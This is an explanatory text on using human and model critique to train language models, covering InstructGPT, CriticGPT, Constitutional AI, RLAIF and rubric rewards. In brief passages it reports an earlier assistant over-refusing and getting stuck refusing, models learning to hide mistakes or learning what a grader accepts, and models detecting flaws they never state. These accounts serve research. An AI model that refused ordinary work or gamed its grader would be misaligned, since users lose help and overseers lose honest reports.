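Information theory gives a rough way to compare the forms of critique. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, so a pairwise choice carries at most one bit. The number of possible responses sets the limit for the other forms. Real judgements carry less than these limits because some responses are predictable.

| Form | Most information per judgement | Cost | Consistency |
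|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 1 bit | Low: two answers to read | Labellers agreed on 70–77% of choices in the studies below |
| Ranking of several answers | 4.6 bits for four answers, 18.5 for nine | Higher per task, low per pair | Similar to pairs, but one careless ranking affects many pairs |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits | Low: one answer to read | Weaker, because labellers use the scale differently |
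| Written comment | No fixed limit | High: labellers must find and explain a fault | Hard to measure, because two people may name different real faults |

Unlike a ranking, a score can show that every answer to a prompt is bad. But one labeller's 5 may be another's 6, and the same person may become stricter over a long day. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of a code-reviewing model called CriticGPT, combined scoring with comparison. Labellers scored four items side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers then used only the order of the scores, because people's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across separate tasks.

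Developers can also save money by choosing pairs carefully. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues describe, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. If the answers in each pair differ equally in other respects, the first comparison gives about five times as much information as the second.

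### Why nine answers do not give 36 separate lessons

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The roughly 33,000 prompts in the training set would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped the ties.

Much of the information in these pairs is redundant. If a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C, so the third pair adds no information about the labeller's order. A ranking of nine answers therefore contains at most 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 pairs.

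Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. When a prompt had nine answers, each appeared in eight pairs, so the reward model could train on the same answer eight times in a single pass, which led it to overfit. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch and averaging their losses. The reward model then processed each answer only once, producing nine scores from which the program calculated all 36 differences. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model still overfitted quickly if it went through the data more than once, whereas the instruction-tuned model had benefited from 16 passes.

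### What disagreement means for the reward model

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because labellers disagree, a reward model that always predicts the majority view will still be marked wrong whenever the test label comes from someone in the minority.

The agreement rate sets bounds on how well such a perfect model could do. Suppose a share p of labellers would prefer the first of two answers. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability

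p² + (1 − p)²

and the best possible prediction matches a random labeller with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If opinion divides equally sharply on every pair, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time. But suppose instead that labellers all agree on 45% of pairs and might as well toss a coin on the rest. They would still agree with one another about 72.6% of the time, and now the perfect model would also be right only 72.6% of the time.

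InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on. That is close to the best possible result in the coin-toss case and well short of it in the other. A developer would need several labels on the same pairs to find out which case is closer to the truth. The comparison is also rough because ties may count differently in the two percentages.

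To test the reward models on new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% for labellers in the training set to 69.6% for those left out. The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences, and only a few specific to the people they were trained on. But all five groups came from the same screened pool, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict the choices of people recruited elsewhere.

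OpenAI selected its main group of labellers partly for agreeing with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This is evidence that screening alone did not produce the main group's agreement, although the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty. In the earlier summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

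### Training on written comments

A comment can name the fault in an answer, but a reward model of the usual kind needs a preference or a score. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned comments into demonstrations instead:

1. A model writes an answer, and a person comments on it.
2. A model reads the answer and the comment and writes several improved versions, called refinements.
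3. A program selects the refinement that seems to follow the comment best.
4. Another model trains to reproduce the selected refinement when given only the original prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised training, and the critique affects what the model imitates. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 this way, on highly rated answers.

Only a large model could do the second step. When the researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time.

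For the main test, the researchers wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A deployed InstructGPT model produced 20 refinements of each summary, and a program picked the one whose numerical representation was closest to the comment's. After GPT-3 was trained on the 100 selected refinements, evaluators preferred its summaries to those written by Reddit users 51.0% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The rate was 44.0% when GPT-3 was trained on the unrefined summaries, and 35.0% for InstructGPT itself.

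In a larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, the same group (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) hired annotators to comment on up to 5,000 summaries. Each comment addressed the summary's most important shortcoming. The annotators also compared two other summaries of each post and wrote an ideal one. They agreed on 70% of a selected set of comparisons. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000.

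Choosing refinements by their numerical closeness to the comment no longer worked. Evaluators preferred the selected refinement to a random one only 48.3% of the time. The researchers think the hired annotators' comments were more varied than their own, which had often described what the summary should include. They switched to asking a language model whether each refinement followed the comment, and averaged its answers over five phrasings of the question. This raised the figure to 56.0%. Evaluators preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65.0% of the time, so their liking for detail may account for some of the gains in such experiments.

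With 5,000 examples, the results against human-written summaries were:

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, which wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

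The new human summaries were much better, which partly explains the fall from 51.0% in the first study to 31.3% here. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own in 72% of comparisons. But with only 100 comments, the trained model did worse than text-davinci-001, which it had beaten in the first study.

Training on refinements did better than training on human summaries at every dataset size, even though the human summaries were generally of higher quality. With 5,000 examples, the lead was only 2.4 points, about the size of its standard error. One possible reason for the lead is that GPT-3 could predict the refinements better than the human summaries even before this training, so it may have learned to imitate them more closely.

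A further check separated the effect of the comments from the effect of rewriting. Evaluators preferred a rewritten summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had received no comment, and 63.9% of the time when it had. Selecting the best of five refinements raised this to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from a second attempt, which needs no human labour. Comments did make the model more likely to fix the most important fault, which it did in 49.6% of refinements with the comment and 30.8% without.

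The last row of the table comes from a separate evaluation, but the gain is too large to be due to chance. The model seems to have learned different things from comments and comparisons, so a developer who can afford to collect both has a reason to do so. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, used similar training with comments written by a model.

### Models that help people find faults

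People give poor critique when they miss what is wrong with an answer. If they reward answers that merely look good, training can teach a model to hide its mistakes. One remedy is to give labellers a model that points out possible faults, since checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They had people write summaries, critiques and corrections, then trained OpenAI models to imitate this writing. In one example, the model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

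Labellers who had the model's help recorded about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. Some summaries contained faults that people had planted to mislead the reader, and assisted labellers found those 50% more often. The model had directly suggested most of the faults that assisted labellers recorded, so the labellers were largely deciding which suggestions to accept.

More recorded faults don't necessarily mean better judgement, because the model produced a critique whenever it was asked for one, even if the summary was perfect. Only a separate score estimated whether the summary had a fault. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with recognition as models grew, which suggests that a model may detect problems that never appear in its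 critiques.

CriticGPT applied the idea to code and used reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Given a question and an answer in code, it quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In one example, the code was meant to restrict access to files in one directory but checked only whether the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT's comment was that an attacker could get around this by giving another directory a similar name.

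Critiques of code are hard to judge because the judge may not know what bugs the code contains. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They asked the contractors to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. To produce the training data, the contractor who had inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's description of the bug. In the tests, contractors saw four critiques and the description of the bug without knowing who had written each critique, and nobody rated their own work. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how useful it was overall.

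The human critics came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On inserted bugs, judges preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

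The smaller margin probably better reflects ordinary use. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on the test that used them. But a person had already spotted the natural mistakes, so those were easier for people to find. ChatGPT had no special training on inserted bugs and still did better than the contractors, so familiarity with such bugs can't explain the whole difference.

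CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms, and the researchers could adjust this balance when selecting a critique. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidates, added a bonus to each one's reward-model score based on the number of passages it quoted, and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

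Teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the models alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. Contractors received CriticGPT's critique in the form they were filling in and could delete, edit or add comments. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove bad ones. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reports that a second contractor preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

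CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. A reward model trained on those labels would have learned to score the errors highly. The experiments measured the quality of critiques but did not test whether an assistant trained with them would make fewer mistakes. They compared 2024 contractors with models from the GPT-4 family, so the margins are out of date even if the design remains useful.

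### Paying for expertise

McAleese and colleagues thought their contractors missed bugs mainly because people working alone made fewer comments, and then because of gaps in specialist knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library. Some bugs were also very hard to find.

Recent statistical work, which Liu and colleagues review in their 2026 survey, treats expertise as something to allocate. It gives each labeller a reliability β and assumes that the probability of preferring the better answer is

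1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the difference between the two answers' true scores. With a difference of 1, a labeller with β = 0 is guessing, one with β = 1 chooses correctly 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. A developer can estimate β from past labels and send difficult comparisons to reliable people.

A model with a single β per person treats a good judge of code as an equally good judge of poetry. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that let reliability vary with the type of prompt, including one from 2026 that chooses the prompt and the labeller together. These methods can reserve expensive specialists for prompts where specialist knowledge matters. But they still treat one ranking as correct and labellers as differing only in how often they identify it. If most labellers prefer polite answers, these methods would rate one who prefers blunt answers as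 unreliable.

### Whose preferences count

Pooling judgements can override a minority's preference even when every labeller is careful. Suppose 70% of people prefer a direct answer to some question and 30% prefer a cautious one. A reward model with one score per answer can represent this split accurately by scoring the direct answer about 0.85 higher. But it can't rank the answers differently for the two groups, so training will favour the direct answer for everyone. More labels from the same population would make the 70% estimate more precise without solving this problem.

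Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim in *Position*: no method of training on human feedback can represent a large and varied population, withstand attacks and unfamiliar situations, and remain practical to run. In their example, annotators in San Francisco like a response for its directness, while annotators in Tokyo find it impolite. Including both groups makes the training data less consistent. Stronger regularisation, such as a heavier KL penalty, protects the model from this noise but pulls it back towards the majority's preferences.

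Sahoo and colleagues support the claim with a lower bound on computation that grows in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so each extra dimension doubles the bound. The bound is a less serious obstacle when people's preferences in one situation reveal something about their preferences in the next, as they usually do. Sahoo and colleagues propose avoiding the bound by limiting the values or the threats that a system has to cover.

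Their definition of representativeness is also weaker than the usual meaning of the word. It requires only that a model's estimated value be close to the average value people would assign to it, and that average can be high even if a minority strongly dislikes the model. The average is also easy to estimate for any one model. If people rate the model between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 9,600 people gives an average within 0.01 of the true one 95% of the time, however large the population.

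Some of their description of current practice doesn't fit InstructGPT. They say datasets usually contain 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than OpenAI collected in 2022. They also describe majority voting among annotators, which was impossible for most InstructGPT comparisons because each had only one label. Their complaint about narrow recruitment is better supported. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers from two regions, and rankings from more people like them would not have captured the preferences of people who were left out.

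Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no single system could match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested giving more weight to the judgements of the people an answer particularly affects, such as members of a minority group when a text concerns that group. Sahoo and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users separately and trains for the worst-served group. Other researchers build personalised reward models that take in information about the user as well as the answer. A developer using any of these methods still has to decide which groups to recognise and what to do when they conflict. Ouyang and colleagues also note that even if each group had its own model, those models could still affect the rest of society.

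## Using a language model as the critic

Human critique is slow and expensive, so most InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one person. A language model can label as many pairs of answers as a developer can afford. Liu and colleagues describe this statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The later training steps can stay the same. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Whether it works depends on how closely the critic's judgements match people's and how the critic's biases affect the model trained on its judgements.

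### Constitutional AI: critique that produces demonstrations

Anthropic tried this partly because crowdworkers had rewarded its earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial and could get stuck refusing for the rest of a conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Instead of using human labels about harm, they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

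They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful and nothing more, so it answered harmful requests as readily as any others. The supervised half of the method then went as follows:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A written instruction asks the same model to point out what is harmful in its answer.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harm.
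4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random, until there are four revisions.
5. A base model trains on the original prompts paired with the revisions.

In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. Its critique is that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The revision advises the user against it and gives those reasons. The training example contains only the request and the revision, so the new model learns to give the better answer straight away.

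Each of the 16 principles for this half is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many are similar, general requests to find anything harmful, unethical or illegal. Others are narrower, such as a request to check whether the answer is suitable for young children. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers put a few worked examples in its prompt.

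They used 42,496 harmful prompts written by people and another 140,335 generated by a model. With four revised answers per prompt, this produced about 731,000 answers. To preserve helpfulness, they also included two answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The first stage of Constitutional AI is instruction tuning, because the model learns by imitating examples, but critique has improved those examples. The second stage uses critique to supply the reward. Scheurer and colleagues also trained a model on answers refined through critique, except that people wrote the comments.

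### What repeated revision changed

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, and the helpfulness score fell. They warn that high scores are less reliable. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

One published chain of revisions starts with a question about stealing from a grocery store. The helpful model suggested going at busy times and taking small items. Its first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The second critique called that answer perfect, and the second revision hardly changed it. The fourth critique was that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle about children had been randomly selected for that step.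 The last revision repeated most of the earlier advice but no longer mentioned that theft is illegal.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. When the researchers asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse, but it made almost no difference for large ones. Scheurer and colleagues similarly found that much of the improvement in summaries came from simply making a second attempt. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because they may reveal some of the model's reasoning.

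### From principles to a reward model

In the second half, the model from the first half writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. This half, like the first, has 16 principles. One is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

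A program then reads the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" and scales them to add up to one. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The reward model trains on these fractions. Bai and colleagues got much better results with them than with labels that only named the better answer, probably because the fractions were fairly well calibrated. When the label for A was near 0.75, A was the better answer about three quarters of the time.

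The researchers also let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose an option. The reasoning usually ended by naming one, which pushed the probability of each option close to 0 or 1. Models trained with these probabilities as labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF. People still supplied the principles, the worked examples and all the judgements of helpfulness, including those used to train the model that wrote the revisions.

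The reinforcement learning half also discourages harm, but Bai and colleagues kept the supervised half because it first shifts the model's answers in the right direction, which reduces the need for exploration and shortens the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the model produces. If almost every answer to a harmful request gives instructions, the critic will mostly be choosing between two bad answers.

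### The test with 438 comparisons

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could judge answers well enough to be critics. In earlier work, Anthropic's researchers had written 221 conversations, each ending with two answers ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models now chose the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder comparisons. Most concerned subtle harms, and some ranked a harmless and helpful answer above an evasive one.

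The researchers tested language models against reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, using all 438 comparisons. The language models answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. Writing out their reasoning substantially improved the larger language models' choices, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The results were close enough to the reward models' that the researchers predicted language models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, would be competitive.

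The researchers decided which answers in this test were correct. The test therefore shows that a model could apply their idea of harm, which is what the method requires, but not that other people would judge harm the same way.

### Ratings after each half

Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose between their answers at each step. The researchers converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their scores.

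After the supervised half of training, the model was more helpful and more harmless than the base model. It was less helpful than two models trained with human feedback, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its harmlessness rating fell between theirs. After the second half, it was rated clearly more harmless than all of these models, without becoming much less helpful. The version whose critic reasoned in writing seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose critic did not.

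The comparison with human feedback wasn't quite fair, though. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels about harm were collected earlier, without that instruction, and had probably trained the older model to be evasive. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the older model's rating. The result therefore reflects a better instruction as well as a different critic.

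Too much reinforcement learning made some answers harsh and added stock phrases to others, assuring users that they were valued and cared for, even in reply to a question about racial superiority. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

### Publishing the principles

Rewriting a principle is much easier than collecting new human labels. Outsiders can also read 16 short principles and object to one, but they can't read tens of thousands of preference labels and work out their combined effect, even if a company publishes them. Bai and colleagues argue that developers always choose some principles, even if they leave them implicit. The team chose its own list ad hoc for research and thought that a larger group should redo it.

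A published principle only partly determines the critic's labels. How the critic judges what is "wise" or "ethical" depends on what it learned from its training text, and a different model might apply the same principle differently. Readers would need to see many of the labels to know how the critic applied the principle.

Anthropic still trains with a constitution. Its earlier page, *Claude's Constitution*, described using the document at two points in training, matching the two halves of the 2022 method. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company now uses the constitution at various stages of training, and it plays a more central role than before. Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data: material that helps it learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings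 of possible responses. The last two resemble the revisions and comparisons of 2022.

The current text, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), covers the company's mainline, general-access models. Some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared the two kinds of critic more fairly. They had a language model relabel the pairs in existing datasets of human preferences. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's, and used each for reinforcement learning. The critic was the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the model being trained was the smallest.

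People then ranked the results. The baseline for summaries was a model tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and for dialogue it was an instruction-tuned model. The "adjusted" columns estimate what the rate would have been if both answers had been the same length.

| First model against second | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critique against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
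| Human critique against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI critique against human critique | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human critique in the unadjusted columns is statistically significant. AI critique did better in a third task, where people judged whether each answer was harmless. The baseline gave harmless answers 64% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human critique and 88% for the model trained on AI critique.

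Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also trained a reward model on both sets of summary labels together, but it did no better than one trained on human labels alone. Liu and colleagues mention work from 2026 that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones to provably recover human preferences under certain conditions.

The AI critic achieved these results despite predicting human choices less well. On held-out pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the critic. The prompt whose reward model agreed with people more often, 77.9% against 74.2%, led to the worse summarisation model. Accuracy on held-out preferences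 can be used to detect a bad critic, but it may not show which of two reasonable ones is better. They concluded that judging a reward model's usefulness requires training with it and having people evaluate the result.

A critic doesn't have to be larger than the model it trains. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, its labels agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Evaluators still preferred the model trained with those labels to the baseline in 68% of comparisons, or 59% after the adjustment for length.

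### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model learns from answers sampled before reinforcement learning begins. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those samples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the critic score every new answer directly.

The critic's prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. A program reads the probability of each possible score and takes the weighted average:

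score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the critic assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the probability-weighted average is 7.1. The program then rescales this average to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

With the smallest PaLM 2 model as critic, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. They also preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of the model trained through a reward model with a critic of the same size. For helpful dialogue, the critic was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, so the model improved by training on judgements it could already make. Its win rate over the baseline was 66%.

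The drawback is that the critic has to run throughout reinforcement learning. In the usual arrangement, the critic labels a dataset once, so a developer can use a much larger one.

### Grading with a rubric

A score of 7.1 doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into separate criteria, each with a weight. The critic decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them:

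r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A developer might write three criteria for the answer: it should warn that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5), tell the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3), and use plain language (weight 2). An answer that warns about bleeding in plain language but doesn't mention a doctor or pharmacist scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

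The weights also determine how much a serious failure lowers the score. An answer that omits only the warning scores 0.5, although it could do real harm. The developer can increase the first criterion's weight or give no credit to answers that fail it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions with no single checkable answer. Their paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, treats a verifiable reward, such as a check against the known answer to a maths problem, as a rubric with a single criterion.

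OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each question as a guide. The researchers wanted criteria that drew on expert knowledge, covered the different ways an answer can be good or bad, reflected their relative importance, and made sense when read alone. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

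One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives credit for the formula, for the safe dose and for explaining the difference, so correct arithmetic alone can't earn full marks.

A chemistry rubric shows how model-written criteria can go wrong. The question was about the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric listed explaining "immulcifiers" as an important criterion. The reference answer was a single sentence about boric acid, so most of the seven criteria must have come from the question and the model's own knowledge.

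### Results of training on medical rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the critic. In the best version, the critic read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of separate verdicts that were then added up. This improved results over a critic with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse because it missed what mattered in each case.

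In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from the critic | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer for the critic | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
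| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only when the model writing them had seen a good answer. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the critic with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. Much of the improvement over a plain score came from giving the critic a good answer in some form.

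Small differences between these scores may not be meaningful, since rubrics written by o3-mini with reference answers scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another that appears to use the same set-up. In the second experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Including enough criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them correctly.

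HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation. The trained model may therefore have learned partly what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain this way, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

### A 2026 study with a known right answer

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at Cohere designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a word or using a set number of bullet points, so that a simple program could check whether an answer followed them. They withheld that program from the critic during training and used it to measure how well the critic had done.

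DeepSeek's R1 model turned each prompt into a checklist, which is a rubric whose items have equal weight. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, then judged whether an answer met each item. For example, if a user asks for three bullet points that mention Paris and leave out the word "travel", an answer that meets only two of these requirements scores 2/3.

On IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, the score rose from 73.89% to 84.20% with the 20-billion-parameter critic and to 85.00% with the 120-billion-parameter one. Training with the checking program itself reached 88.92%. The researchers then looked for the source of the remaining gap by varying the critic and the checklist separately, in shorter training runs:

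| Critic | Checklist by the untrained Command R7B | Checklist by DeepSeek-R1 | True list of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.07% | 82.41% | 85.90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.97% | 84.00% | 86.58% |

In these runs, the checking program reached 87.20%, and the larger critic came within a point of it when given the true list of requirements. Compared with using the smaller critic and the poor checklist, improving the checklist alone added 7.3 points, and using a critic six times as large added 5.9. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve the checklist before paying for a larger critic.

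Dash and colleagues also explain when a checklist should do better than a single verdict. If a critic's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average of K yes-or-no judgements is at most 1/(4K), so five items give at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.25 for one judgement. Correlated errors reduce this benefit. But partial credit rewards answers that fail the task as a whole. If all three requirements about Paris are compulsory, an answer that meets only two has failed but still scores 2/3.

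The results fit this account. With the smaller critic, training on checklists gave 84.20% and training on single verdicts gave 80.80%. With the larger and more reliable critic, single verdicts did slightly better, at 85.58% against 85.00% for checklists.

A rubric can still be useful where answers can be checked mechanically. A verifiable reward for a maths problem depends only on the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer receives the full reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

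### Errors of model critics and how to check for them

A critic may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by swapping the two answers and asking again. A critic that judges only the content should pick the same answer both times, even though its position has changed. The largest PaLM 2 model instead chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle-sized one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest model mostly chose the answer shown first, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the one shown second.

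To reduce the effect of answer order, they averaged the critic's judgements from both orders. If the critic gives an answer a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.6. When the order decides the result, the label is close to 0.5, so the pair has little influence on the reward model. Averaging doubles the number of calls to the critic.

In the same experiments, training on human and AI critique lengthened summaries by about the same amount, from an average of 132 characters for the baseline to 161 and 164 respectively. To estimate how much length influenced the evaluators, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winning summary from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to predict the win rate at equal lengths. The AI-trained model's win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, so length may account for more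 than half of its lead over 50%. This estimate depends on how well the regression captures the effect of length. A developer can run the same regression on a model critic's labels to measure how well length alone predicts its preferences.

A critic may also favor answers that resemble its own. Dash and colleagues point out that if a critic shares its training with the model it judges, it may be most overconfident about the answers that model produces most easily. A fixed test set can miss this because its answers come from other models. A safer check is to have people label a sample of the current model's answers, or have a critic from a different model family judge them again, and see whether the original critic's ratings are unusually high.

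*Strictness and leniency.* A single accuracy figure can hide which way a critic errs. Using their checking program, Dash and colleagues measured how often the critics accepted good answers and rejected bad ones:

| Critic and method | Accepted when correct | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole answer | 47.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, item by item | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole answer | 55.2% | 70.9% |
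| GPT-OSS-120B, item by item | 86.0% | 71.2% |

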